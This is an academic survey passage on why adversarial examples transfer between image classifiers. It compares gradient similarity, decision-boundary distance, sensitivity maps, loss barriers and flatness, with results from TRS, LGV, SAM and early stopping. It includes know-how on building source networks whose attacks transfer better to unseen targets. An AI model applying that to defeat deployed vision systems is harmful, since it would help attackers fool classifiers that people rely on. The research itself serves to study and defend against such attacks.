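Noise in the input gradients of two networks lowers the cosine between them. Suppose each gradient has a stable part of length 1 and unrelated noise of length 2. The squared length of each gradient is 1 + 4 = 5, so a cosine of 0.5 between the stable parts is measured as 0.5/5 = 0.1. If the noise is independent from copy to copy, averaging each gradient over 16 slightly altered copies of the image reduces the noise to length 0.5 and raises the cosine to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

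Whether to average depends on the attack. A one-step attack follows the noisy gradient, so the unaveraged cosine is the right measure for it. The averaged version describes the loss over a small neighbourhood and is likely to be more relevant to a multi-step attack.

For PGD, the cosine at the unaltered image describes only the start of the attack. If $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, the total rise in the target's loss is approximately

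$$\Delta L_t\approx\sum_k(x_{k+1}-x_k)^\top\nabla_xL_t(x_k)$$

For example, an attack might take ten steps of length 0.05 along the source's gradient, while the target's gradient has length 2 throughout. If the cosine between the two gradients stays at 0.3, the target's loss rises by 0.3, as in the first example. If the cosine is 0.3 at the original image and 0 afterwards, the loss rises by only 0.03. Gradients can also be orthogonal at the original image and align later.

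Measuring alignment at every step would fix this, but it requires running the attack on the source and computing the target's gradient at each point. Testing the finished adversarial example on the target takes a single forward pass. Alignment along the path can help explain transfer, but using it to predict transfer takes more computation than testing transfer directly.

### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

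*TRS* (2021), named after its ensemble training method, Transferability Reduced Smooth, derives bounds on transfer that depend on how quickly gradients change. In the paper, a network is $\beta$-smooth if moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the loss gradient by at most $\beta d$. When $\beta=0$, the loss is linear in the input.

For a targeted attack with a budget $\epsilon$ on total length, the upper bound is

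$$P(\text{transfer})\le\frac{\xi_s+\xi_t}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$ are the networks' average losses on unaltered images, $B$ is the largest length of either network's gradient, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either network gives the attacker's target class before the attack. $S_{\max}$ is the largest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients at any input and label. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

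Suppose both average losses are 0.05, $\ell_{\min}=5$, $B=2$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\beta=0.9$. If the gradients are identical, the bound is 0.1/0.1 = 100%, which rules nothing out. If they are orthogonal everywhere, the bound is 0.1/0.69, or about 15%. Raising $\beta$ to 1.5 pushes it above 100% even with orthogonal gradients, because gradients in a less smooth network can become more aligned within the perturbation budget.

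The lower bound is

$$P(\text{transfer})\ge(1-\alpha)-(\eta_s+\eta_t)-\frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)+c_s(1-\alpha)}{c_t+\epsilon}-\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_t+\epsilon}\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$$

The attack fails on the source network with probability at most $\alpha$. The two networks' error rates on unaltered images are $\eta_s$ and $\eta_t$, and $S_{\min}$ is the lowest cosine similarity over all inputs and labels. The constants $c_s$ and $c_t$ are computed by comparing the loss of the attacker's class before the attack with the lowest loss of any class afterwards, dividing by the length of the gradient, and allowing for smoothness.

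This bound is hard to apply to real networks. The attacker's target class usually has a high loss before the attack, so $c_t$ is normally negative. The bound can then be positive only if the cosine exceeds 0.5 at every input. Networks with nearly orthogonal gradients have cosines far below that, so the bound can't explain the transfer between them. The bound also depends on the extreme cosines over all inputs, which nobody can compute, and an average over test images is not a valid replacement.

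### Training networks to have different gradients

The training method in *TRS* adds a penalty for each pair of networks in an ensemble:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(g_1,g_2)\big|+\lambda_b\max_{\hat x}\Big(\lVert\nabla L_1(\hat x)\rVert_2+\lVert\nabla L_2(\hat x)\rVert_2\Big)$$

The first term pushes the gradients towards being orthogonal. It uses the absolute value of the cosine because at −1, any change that helps one network harms the other. The second term penalises the length of the gradients at $\hat x$, the point with the largest gradients found by a search near each training image. This is a practical way to make the networks smoother.

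The paper compares the full method with a version that has only the first term and with one that penalises gradient length only at the training images. The table gives the accuracy of the whole ensemble on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Alignment penalty only | With gradient length at training images | Full TRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, budget 0.02 | 56.1% | 35.8% | 44.2% |
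| 50-step PGD, budget 0.01 | 0.0% | 15.7% | 50.5% |
| 50-step PGD, budget 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 15.1% |

The ensemble trained with only the alignment penalty did best against the one-step attack, but PGD defeated it completely with half the budget. Training apparently separated the members' gradients at the images where the penalty was computed but left shared weaknesses nearby. Low cosine similarity between gradients on unaltered images can therefore be misleading, especially for networks trained to achieve it.

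Transfer between ensemble members followed the same pattern. Under 50-step PGD, only TRS and an earlier method, DVERGE, had low transfer within the ensemble. Transfer was not low in GAL, which penalises gradient similarity but does not encourage smoothness. TRS also held up better against attacks from separately trained ensembles. With a perturbation budget of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, it kept over 25% accuracy, while every other ensemble fell below 6%.

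It is unclear how much of this comes from dissimilarity. Shorter gradients make a network harder to attack from any source, so transfer would fall even if alignment stayed the same. In the paper's ablation, the smoothness term contributed slightly more to robustness than the alignment term. Normalised transfer rates would help separate the two effects.

### Measuring the distance between boundaries

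Comparing decision boundaries doesn't require a linear approximation of the loss. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measures the distance between two models' boundaries by moving an image along a line until each model changes its prediction. If the predictions change at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$, the boundaries are $|d_1-d_2|$ apart along that line.

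*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* measures the distance between two models' decision boundaries along three lines from each input. The lines lead towards the nearest test input of another class, an adversarial example, and a random input that the first model assigns to another class. The paper compares logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network on handwritten digits and malware. For most model pairs and directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to the first model's boundary.

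An attack that overshoots the source's boundary often transfers because the target's boundary is usually close to the source's. For two neural networks trained on the digits, the source's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart. The gap grew to 0.63 when the target had adversarial training. An attack of length 5 is much longer than 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27, so it was usually long enough to cross both boundaries. The gap may be much larger than average for some images, and it was also much larger for attacks made on the SVM.

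The small effect of adversarial training may not hold for newer robust networks, because in tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks generated on an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never fooled a robust one.

The method needs only predictions from the target, but many of them. Tramèr and colleagues search in steps of 0.05, so covering a distance of 5 takes up to 100 predictions per image, direction and model. The result describes three lines through the input space, which has 784 dimensions for a small digit image and 150,528 for a typical ImageNet input.

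### Counting shared directions

Tramèr and colleagues also estimate how many independent directions an attack can take by looking for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each raise the loss enough to change the prediction. If the required rise is a fraction $a$ of the rise from a full step along the gradient, there are at most $1/a^2$ such directions, rounded down and limited by the number of pixels. For example, if $a$ is 1/5, there are at most 25.

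| Pair of digit classifiers | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional networks | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions applies only to the fully connected pair, with a perturbation length of 5. For the convolutional pair, the average was just over two. Longer perturbations would generally increase these counts, so they are not fixed properties of the networks. Random perturbations drawn from the space spanned by the successful directions still fooled the convolutional target 63% of the time, so the region it shared with the source extended beyond a few isolated lines.

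Some shared directions come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, without using a network, and shifted each digit along it towards the other class. This lowered accuracy from at least 98% to 39% for a linear model, 51% for a quadratic model, 43% for a fully connected network and 76% for a convolutional network. A transferred attack may partly exploit such a direction, which almost any model trained on the data would share.

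Adversarial examples can also fail to transfer between two accurate, vulnerable models. Another experiment added a pair of coloured pixels to the digits, which a quadratic model could use as a perfect clue but a linear model could not. Both models remained easy to attack, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other.

### Agreement across planes

Somepalli and others (2022) compare the regions between decision boundaries. They choose three images, take the plane through them, and use both networks to classify many points on it. The score is the share of points on which the networks predict the same class, averaged over many sets of three images. Unlike an attack, this test treats both networks the same way and needs no gradients.

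Comparing decision boundaries on 500 planes, with a grid of 50×50 points on each, takes 1.25 million passes through each network. Researchers can store the results and reuse them when comparing either network with others.

The larger problem for predicting transfer is that nearly all of the score comes from blends of images that an attack with a budget of 8/255 could not produce. Two photographs usually have at least one pixel that is dark in one and bright in the other, so an attack with this budget can move only about 3% of the way from the first photograph towards the second. On a grid with 50 points along each side, that is one or two points.

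Planes that include an adversarial direction would be more relevant. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* mapped such planes and found that the boundaries of different networks aligned very well, even though their gradients were nearly orthogonal. But it used only one example image, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement of how well the boundaries align in general.

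### Adversarial Sensitivity Maps

Some defences have no usable gradient. JPEG compression rounds values, and purifiers that add random noise can return a different image each time. Wang and colleagues developed Adversarial Sensitivity Maps to compare such systems. They also argue that ordinary cosine similarity is unsuitable for robust classifiers because it includes many pixels that these networks barely respond to.

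**For systems with gradients,** the map has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. The entry is +1 or −1, following the sign of the gradient, if the gradient's size exceeds 0.00001. Otherwise it is 0. The similarity of two maps is their cosine, which simplifies to

$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{n_1n_2}}$$

where $a$ is the number of entries with the same nonzero sign in both maps, $b$ is the number with opposite signs, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of nonzero entries. Wang and colleagues average this over 100 images.

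If every gradient value exceeds the threshold, the score is the cosine between the two networks' one-step perturbations under a per-pixel budget. The fixed threshold is a weakness because a very confident network can have tiny gradients everywhere. Its map is then empty, and the method sets the similarity to 0. Keeping a fixed share of each network's largest values would avoid this.

For purifiers, the method adds random noise to the image and measures how the purified image changes. It uses five noise patterns that move each value up or down by 16/255. It averages ten runs of the purifier for each pattern and for the original image, for a total of 60 runs per image.

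| Entry | Response of the purified image at that location |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never changes by more than 2/255 |
| −1 | Always changes by more than 2/255 and in the same direction, although the noise there went both up and down |
| +1 | Any other response |

Wang and colleagues treat only the +1 entries as exploitable. At the −1 entries, which they call smooth, the output moves the same way regardless of the noise.

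The similarity formula is the same, but agreement on smooth locations now raises the score. Suppose two purifiers each have 90 smooth and 10 exploitable locations out of 100, with no exploitable location in common. They agree on 80 locations and disagree on 20, so their similarity is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.60. A high score between strong purifiers may therefore reflect what both suppress rather than a shared weakness. Counting only the locations where both have +1 entries would test for shared weaknesses more directly.

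### How closely the maps followed transfer

For classifiers, similarity between the maps broadly followed the pattern of transfer at a budget of 4/255. Similarity was positive between robust networks but near zero if either network was ordinary. Normalised transfer was also highest between robust networks. The image encoders of visual question-answering systems showed the same pattern.

This is limited evidence that the maps work as a predictor. Wang and colleagues compare the two patterns without giving a correlation coefficient, and one could predict much the same groups by knowing only which networks are robust. A stronger test would check whether the maps correctly rank pairs of robust networks.

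Similarity scores from the maps are symmetric, so they also miss large differences between the two directions of transfer, especially with bigger perturbation budgets. With a budget of 16/255, PGD attacks made on a robust Swin-B fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, although similarity between robust and ordinary classifiers was near zero. Attacks made on the robust image encoder FARE succeeded against the ordinary encoder CLIP in 31.0% of cases, close to the 39.6% for direct attacks on CLIP, while attacks made on CLIP succeeded against FARE in 0.4% of cases.

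Every pair of purifiers had positive similarity, but attack transfer depended heavily on the source purifier. Attacks made through DDIM, a fast purifier based on a diffusion model, succeeded 63.6% of the time against DiffPure, a stronger diffusion purifier, while attacks made through a simple averaging filter succeeded 7.4% of the time. DiffPure caused errors on 4.8% of the images even without an attack, so the filter's attacks added few errors.

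Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to the number of sensitive locations. A weak purifier leaves many locations open to attack, so a perturbation made through it may rely on locations that a stronger purifier removes. Similarly, an ordinary classifier is sensitive in many places where a robust one is not.

A directional score could capture this asymmetry by dividing $a-b$ by the number of nonzero entries in the source's map alone. Suppose a robust network has 20 sensitive locations, and an ordinary one has 80 that include all 20 with the same signs. The symmetric similarity is 20/√(20 × 80) = 0.5. The directional score is 20/20 = 1 from the robust network to the ordinary one and 20/80 = 0.25 the other way. Measured transfer is also higher from the robust network to the ordinary one.

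## Comparing loss landscapes

A network's loss also depends on its weights, so researchers can join two trained networks by a path through weight space and measure how far the loss rises along it to get a score for the pair. They can also measure how steeply the loss rises around one network. This steepness describes only that network, but it affects how well attacks made on the network transfer to others.

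### Measuring the barrier between two networks

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of two trained networks with the same architecture. The straight line between them is

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_A+t\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

At $t=0.5$, every weight is the average of the two networks' weights. The researcher builds the network at several points on the line, measures its loss, and finds the largest rise above an even change from one end to the other:

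$$\text{barrier}=\max_t\Big[L(\theta(t))-(1-t)\,L(\theta_A)-t\,L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

The barrier can also be calculated from the error rate instead of the loss. If the two networks have errors of 5% and 7%, which average 6%, and the network halfway between them has an error of 30%, the barrier is 30 − 6 = 24 percentage points. Testing 21 points along the line between the networks on 5,000 images takes 105,000 passes through a network, about a fifth of the number Hwang and colleagues count for the SAT score of one pair.

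A straight line can cross a region of high loss that a curve would avoid. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, therefore train a curve between the two networks:

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_1+t^2\,\theta_B$$

The ends stay fixed, and training adjusts $\theta_1$ to lower the average loss along the curve. Their score for mode connectivity is

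$$\mathrm{mc}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)-L(\gamma(t^*))$$

where $t^*$ is the point on the curve at which the loss differs most from the average of the two ends. In most of their experiments, $L$ is the training error in per cent, so the score lies between −100 and 100. With errors of 5% and 7% and a peak of 30% on the curve, it is 6 − 30 = −24.

A negative score indicates a barrier, and a score near zero means the curve joins the networks without one. A positive score means the curve passes through networks with much lower error than those at its ends. If both ends have an error of 40% and the curve falls to 10%, the score is +30, and training did not find a good solution for either network.

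The score works best when the two networks are about equally accurate. If their errors are 5% and 25%, the average is 15%, and each end of the curve differs from it by 10 points. When the error changes evenly along the curve, the score is therefore −10 or +10, although there is no barrier. The straight-line formula avoids this by comparing the error at each point with the error expected if it changed evenly between the ends. A negative score also depends on the curve that training found, because a more flexible curve might have a lower peak.

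### Why hidden units have to be matched

The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, and this can create a barrier between two networks that compute exactly the same function. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and no bias. Each unit applies ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Network A computes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$$

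Network B is the same network with its two units swapped.

| Network | Hidden weights | Output weights | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | $x$ |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | $x$ |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network at point $t$ on the straight line computes $(1-2t)^2x$. At $t = 1/4$ the output is $x/4$, and at $t = 1/2$ it is zero for every input. A and B have the same representations up to the order of their neurons, the same input gradients and the same adversarial examples, but the loss barrier between them is high.

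A curve does not help in this case, because the first hidden weight must still pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1. At that point only one unit responds to the input, and the network can fit either positive or negative inputs but not both. If the correct output is $x$ and the inputs are symmetric around zero with a mean square of 1, the mean squared error there is at least 0.5.

One spare hidden unit removes the obstacle. It can gradually replace the first unit, whose hidden weight can then change from 1 to −1 without affecting the output. The first unit then gradually replaces the second. The second unit's hidden weight changes in turn, and the second unit replaces the spare. The output stays at $x$ throughout. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result of this kind by Şimşek and others (2021), in which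 one extra unit per layer connects all the reorderings of a minimal network.

For a straight line, the usual remedy is to reorder one network's units before interpolating. With $W_1$ for the weights into a hidden layer and $W_2$ for the weights out of it, a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the units as follows:

$$W_1\to PW_1,\qquad W_2\to W_2P^\top$$

The function stays the same because each unit keeps its own connections. Git Re-Basin, a set of methods that Ainsworth and others published in 2023, looks for the reordering that brings the two networks closest. One of its methods compares the weights directly. For a single hidden layer, it chooses $P$ to maximise

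$$\big\langle W_1^A,\,PW_1^B\big\rangle+\big\langle W_2^A,\,W_2^BP^\top\big\rangle$$

where each bracket multiplies the matching entries of two tables and adds up the results. For networks A and B above, the total is −4 without reordering and +4 after swapping B's units. The swap makes the weights identical and the barrier disappears.

A layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ possible orders, but finding the best one-to-one pairing for a single layer is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Deep networks are harder because reordering one layer changes the best order for its neighbours. The method goes through the layers repeatedly until no order changes, but this does not guarantee the best overall match. Researchers can also pair units by how strongly their activations correlate on the same images.

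Zhao and colleagues describe a conjecture by Entezari and others (2022) that, after suitable reordering, straight lines of low loss connect all the solutions that ordinary training finds. They also give reasons why reordering may not be enough. One is that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weight by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $c$ leaves its function unchanged. If one network has weights of 1 and 1 and another has 10 and 0.1, the average has 5.5 and 0.55, and its output is about three times too large. The error grows with $c$. Zhao and colleagues construct examples in which the barrier on the straight line has no upper limit.

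Averaging also weakens the signal when the matched units are only partly alike. In the first layer, an averaged unit receives the average of the two original units' inputs. If these inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, the variance of their average is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70% of the original, so later layers receive a weaker signal than they were trained on. Jordan and others (2023) lower the barrier by rescaling the averaged units' inputs after interpolation. A reported barrier is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the units were matched and whether the signal was rescaled.

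### What a low barrier says about two networks

Yang and colleagues compared mode connectivity with CKA across thousands of networks, mainly ResNet-18s of different widths trained on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. They averaged the results for each setting over five runs. They computed CKA on the networks' final outputs for blends of training images, because networks that fit the original images almost perfectly would look alike on them.

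Some settings produced well-connected networks with dissimilar outputs, but none produced poorly connected networks with similar outputs. Good connectivity was therefore necessary but not sufficient for high similarity in these experiments.

CKA and connectivity could also move in opposite directions. More training data raised CKA but worsened connectivity, and restoring connectivity required wider networks. Replacing some training labels with wrong ones worsened both measures. The ordinary distance between two networks' weights was less informative than CKA.

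Connectivity can also depend on the networks' shared history. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that a straight line of low loss joins networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, or networks that shared a short period at the start of training. A low barrier between two fine-tuned classifiers may therefore mean only that neither has moved far from the pretrained weights. Those shared weights could still affect transfer, because both classifiers may have inherited the same weaknesses from them.

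Some evidence links barriers to the features networks use. According to Zhao and colleagues, Lubana and others (2023) found that a lack of linear connectivity indicates that two networks rely on different attributes of the input. Juneja and others (2023) found that language models without linear connectivity generalised in different ways. The networks' units must be matched before a barrier can be interpreted this way, since the barrier between A and B in the example came only from the order of their units.

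Networks that rely on the same features may share weaknesses. But researchers normally measure both the loss barrier and CKA on unaltered images, so a low barrier does not directly limit how predictions change under attack. Measuring the loss on adversarial examples along the path between the networks would be more relevant to transfer.

A direct test would be to train many networks of one architecture, measure the loss barrier between each pair after matching, and compare it with the transfer rates in both directions. The networks should differ in training regime as well as random starting weights. Networks that differ only in their seeds may vary too little to reveal a relationship, since Hwang and colleagues found that attacks transferred readily between such networks. Researchers should also check whether the barrier improves on CKA's prediction of transfer.

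The main limitation of interpolation is that both networks must have the same architecture, which rules out even two ResNets of different depth. Barriers could help compare retrained or fine-tuned versions of one network, but they cannot be computed for most pairs of Hwang and colleagues' 69 classifiers.

### Flat regions and better sources

The loss landscape around each network can be measured separately. Researchers usually describe it by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda$, is the curvature in the sharpest direction. Near a minimum, moving the weights a short distance $d$ in that direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda d^2$. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, measures the total curvature across all directions.

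Sharpness in weight space depends on a network's weights as well as the function they compute. For example, if a ReLU unit with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ must reproduce positive inputs with a mean square of 1, and the loss is half the squared error, then the fit is perfect when $aw=1$, and the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is $a^2+w^2$. This eigenvalue is 2 when both weights are 1, but about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1. Both pairs of weights give the same function and the same adversarial examples, so sharpness alone cannot determine transfer. Comparing sharpness is more meaningful for networks with the same architecture and similar training.

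Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks in flatter regions are better sources of transferable adversarial examples. Their method, LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity), takes a trained ResNet-50 and continues training it for five to ten epochs at a constant high learning rate, so that the weights move widely around a region of low loss. It saves the weights four times per epoch, and each step of the attack uses the gradient of a different saved network.

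They tested attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images that all eight targets classified correctly. The table gives transfer rates for four of the targets.

| Source | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Original with random changes to its weights | 60.6% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| One network with the average LGV weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
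| Average LGV weights with random changes | 90.2% | 49.9% | 47.4% | 13.5% |
| All the saved LGV networks | 95.4% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

Averaging the saved weights produces a single network, so its higher transfer rates don't come from attacking several networks at once. Its loss landscape was also much flatter than the original network's, with a largest eigenvalue of 30 rather than 558 and a trace of 1,837 rather than 16,258. Moving the weights a distance of 100 in random directions raised its loss by 0.40 and the original network's by 6.67.

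Gubri and colleagues explain the improvement by a misalignment between source and target. Suppose that, along one direction in input space, the source's loss has a peak that falls linearly to zero at a distance $w$ on either side, and the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted by 1. An attack that reaches the source's peak has no effect on the target if $w=0.5$, but brings the target's loss to half its maximum if $w=2$. A wide peak therefore makes the attack less dependent on the exact position of the source's peak.

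This explanation holds only if flatness in weight space also produces wide peaks in input space. The researchers averaged the loss over planes through 500 images and found that it was much smoother for the LGV networks. The losses of the target networks had a similar but shifted shape, as the explanation assumes. The match was especially close for the ResNet-50 target.

Flatness alone does not ensure good transfer. The saved networks were also flatter than the original, with an average largest eigenvalue of 168, but attacks on them individually transferred less well. Much of LGV's advantage comes from the particular ways its saved networks differ from one another. Using all of them gave transfer rates 16.1 points higher on average than using random changes to their averaged weights.

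Some of this advantage carried over to other networks. When the researchers ran LGV on a second, independently trained network and added the resulting weight changes to the first network's average, transfer was 8.6 points higher than with random changes. They conclude that the geometry has generic properties that different solutions share. But there is no reason to expect the units of independently trained networks to be in the same order, so it is unclear what the solutions share. The improvement might come only from changing some layers more than others. Shuffling the changes within each layer would test this.

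### Early stopping

Flatness may also explain why a partly trained network can be a better source than a fully trained one. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) used five types of network as sources, each saved at different points of training on CIFAR-10. An attack with momentum and a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) reduced the accuracy of five fully trained targets to between 2.2% and 5.6% when the source was the best partly trained ResNet-18, and to between 15.6% and 26.6% when it was the fully trained ResNet-18.

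This result matters for similarity scores because input-gradient alignment did not fully track the change in transfer. Both rose sharply after epoch 30, but in many cases transfer then got worse with further training while alignment hardly fell. A researcher using only the cosine similarity of gradients on unaltered images would have expected transfer to be about as good for the later networks.

The curvature of the loss in input space helped to explain the difference. For every type of network, curvature was lower at the best epoch for transfer than at the end of training. It reached a local minimum at that epoch in all of them except MobileNetV2, which also benefited least from early stopping. A regression on gradient similarity, its square, curvature and the type of source accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy. Miller and Vosoughi report that gradient similarity and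 curvature were both highly significant, but successive epochs of one training run are not independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

The improvement also appeared on ImageNet for four of the five types of source. It did not appear between adversarially trained networks that were robust to multi-step attacks, so early stopping does not always yield a better source.

One earlier explanation was that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023), a follow-up to LGV, tested this by training networks on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. If the explanation were right, transfer would have fallen throughout later training on the first dataset and risen on the second. Instead, it peaked at about the same times on both.

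The peaks in transfer followed reductions in the learning rate. In the standard setup, a ResNet-50 trained for 150 epochs, and the learning rate fell by a factor of ten at epochs 50 and 100. For all nine targets, transfer was highest between epochs 51 and 55. Sharpness in weight space dropped abruptly at the same reductions and then slowly rose. When the researchers moved the reduction to epoch 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it. A constant learning rate produced no such peak.

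These observations show that transfer and flatness change together, but the learning rate affects many other properties of a network. A stronger test is to change the flatness directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to have a low loss even at the worst nearby weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the weights, not to the image. At each training step, the method moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. The original method uses $\rho=0.05$, but Gubri and colleagues found that 0.4 was best for transfer, even though it lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

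The table gives unweighted averages of their transfer rates at a budget of 4/255. In slight adversarial training, the network learns to resist only very small perturbations.

| Training of the source | CIFAR-10, nine targets | ImageNet, ten targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 57.4% | 17.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 71.0% | 19.8% |
| Slight adversarial training | 63.7% | 49.9% |
| SAM with $\rho=0.4$ | 86.3% | 48.7% |

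SAM was the best choice for every CIFAR-10 target. On ImageNet, SAM did better against the four ResNet-type targets and VGG-19, but slight adversarial training did better against the other five. Against ViT-B, its transfer rate was 17.4%, compared with 4.0% for SAM.

This pattern fits the idea that the source and target have shifted loss surfaces, which is most plausible when their architectures are similar. Widening the source's peak helps transfer when the target's peak is nearby, but may make little difference if the target's loss has a different shape.

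### Smoothness and similarity together

The sharpness of the loss in weight space is expensive to compare and depends on how the weights are scaled. Smoothness in input space is more directly related to attacks because it describes how quickly the input gradient changes along the way. A simple estimate compares the gradients at two nearby points:

$$\kappa\approx\frac{\lVert\nabla_xL(x+hv)-\nabla_xL(x)\rVert_2}{h}$$

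where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ is a small distance. If the gradient changes by 0.3 over a distance of 0.1, $\kappa$ is 3. This takes two gradient computations per image and direction, and requires no target. A smaller value means a smoother loss in that direction.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* measures smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian and compares smoothness with gradient similarity. The source models for each dataset had the same architecture but were trained differently, so the results reflect the effect of training more than that of architecture. The table averages the paper's CIFAR-10 results over four targets. A positive correlation means smoother or more similar sources had higher transfer rates.

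| Perturbation budget | Correlation with smoothness | Correlation with gradient similarity | Variation that both account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 89% |
| 8/255 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 85% |
| 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 84% |

Similarity matters most when the perturbation budget is small because the attack stays near the original image. With a larger budget, the gradients also have to remain useful further away, so smoothness matters more. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the trend was weaker and similarity was still the better predictor at 16/255, with an average correlation of 0.78, against 0.56 for smoothness.

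The effects of smoothness are clearest when gradient similarity hardly changes. The next table shows four ways to train a smoother source model. Input gradient regularisation penalises large loss gradients, while Jacobian regularisation penalises large changes in the network's scores as the input changes. The similarity column gives the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a ResNet-18 source and a VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10. The other columns give transfer rates to VGG-16 for PGD attacks at 8/255.

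| Training of the source | Gradient similarity, CIFAR-10 | Transfer, CIFAR-10 | Transfer, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| Input gradient regularisation | 0.139 | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.185 | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 0.219 | 96.6% | 76.6% |

Input gradient regularisation raised transfer on CIFAR-10 by almost 22 points without increasing the cosine similarity between source and target gradients. By this measure, the regularised source is no more like the target than the ordinary one. The improvement more likely comes from the regularised source's smoothness, although the penalty may also have changed other properties.

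The results for SAM complicate the explanation based on flatness. The loss in input space was less smooth with SAM than with the two input penalties, especially on CIFAR-10, but SAM transferred better than either on that dataset in most tests. It also raised gradient similarity from 0.141 to 0.196. A flatter region of weight space may therefore help partly because its networks have gradients more like the target's. On ImageNette, the input penalties usually transferred better than SAM.

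Data augmentation can have the opposite effect. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. With a high share of such images, transfer to VGG-16 at 8/255 fell from 71.4% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes this mainly to a loss of gradient similarity, because the source learns from different data than an ordinary target does, which can make even an accurate source transfer poorly.

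The same study also found that LGV can reduce transfer. Applying LGV to a source trained with SAM, but using ordinary training for the extra epochs, lowered transfer to VGG-16 at 4/255 from 65.0% to 57.2%. Using SAM for the extra epochs too raised it to 69.5%. *Going Further* found a similar conflict on ImageNet, where combining LGV with a source trained with SAM was worse than LGV alone for three of the ten targets. Saving networks from a wide region therefore does not always help, because the region has to contain good sources.

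Model alignment, which Ma and others presented at ECCV in 2024, changes similarity more deliberately. Without needing the target, it fine-tunes the source so that its predictions come closer to those of a second, independently trained network called the witness. The fine-tuning can also make the source's loss flatter, so similarity may not be the only reason that attacks from an aligned source transfer better. A useful control would be a source with an equally flat loss that was not trained to imitate the witness.

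### Whether robust networks are better sources

Adversarial training makes the loss in input space smoother, so one might expect robust networks to be good sources for transfer attacks, but the results described earlier are mixed. *Defense That Attacks* supports this expectation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adversarial examples made on a robust ResNet-50 rarely fooled an ordinary one at a perturbation size of 4/255, but those made on a robust Swin-B usually fooled ordinary classifiers at 16/255.

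The strength of the adversarial training explains part of the disagreement, because a strongly robust source can transfer less well than a slightly robust one. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, transfer to ordinary targets first rose and then fell as the perturbation size used in training increased. Small perturbations quickly made the source smoother and only slightly reduced the similarity between its gradients and those of an ordinary network. Larger perturbations added little smoothness but continued to reduce that similarity.

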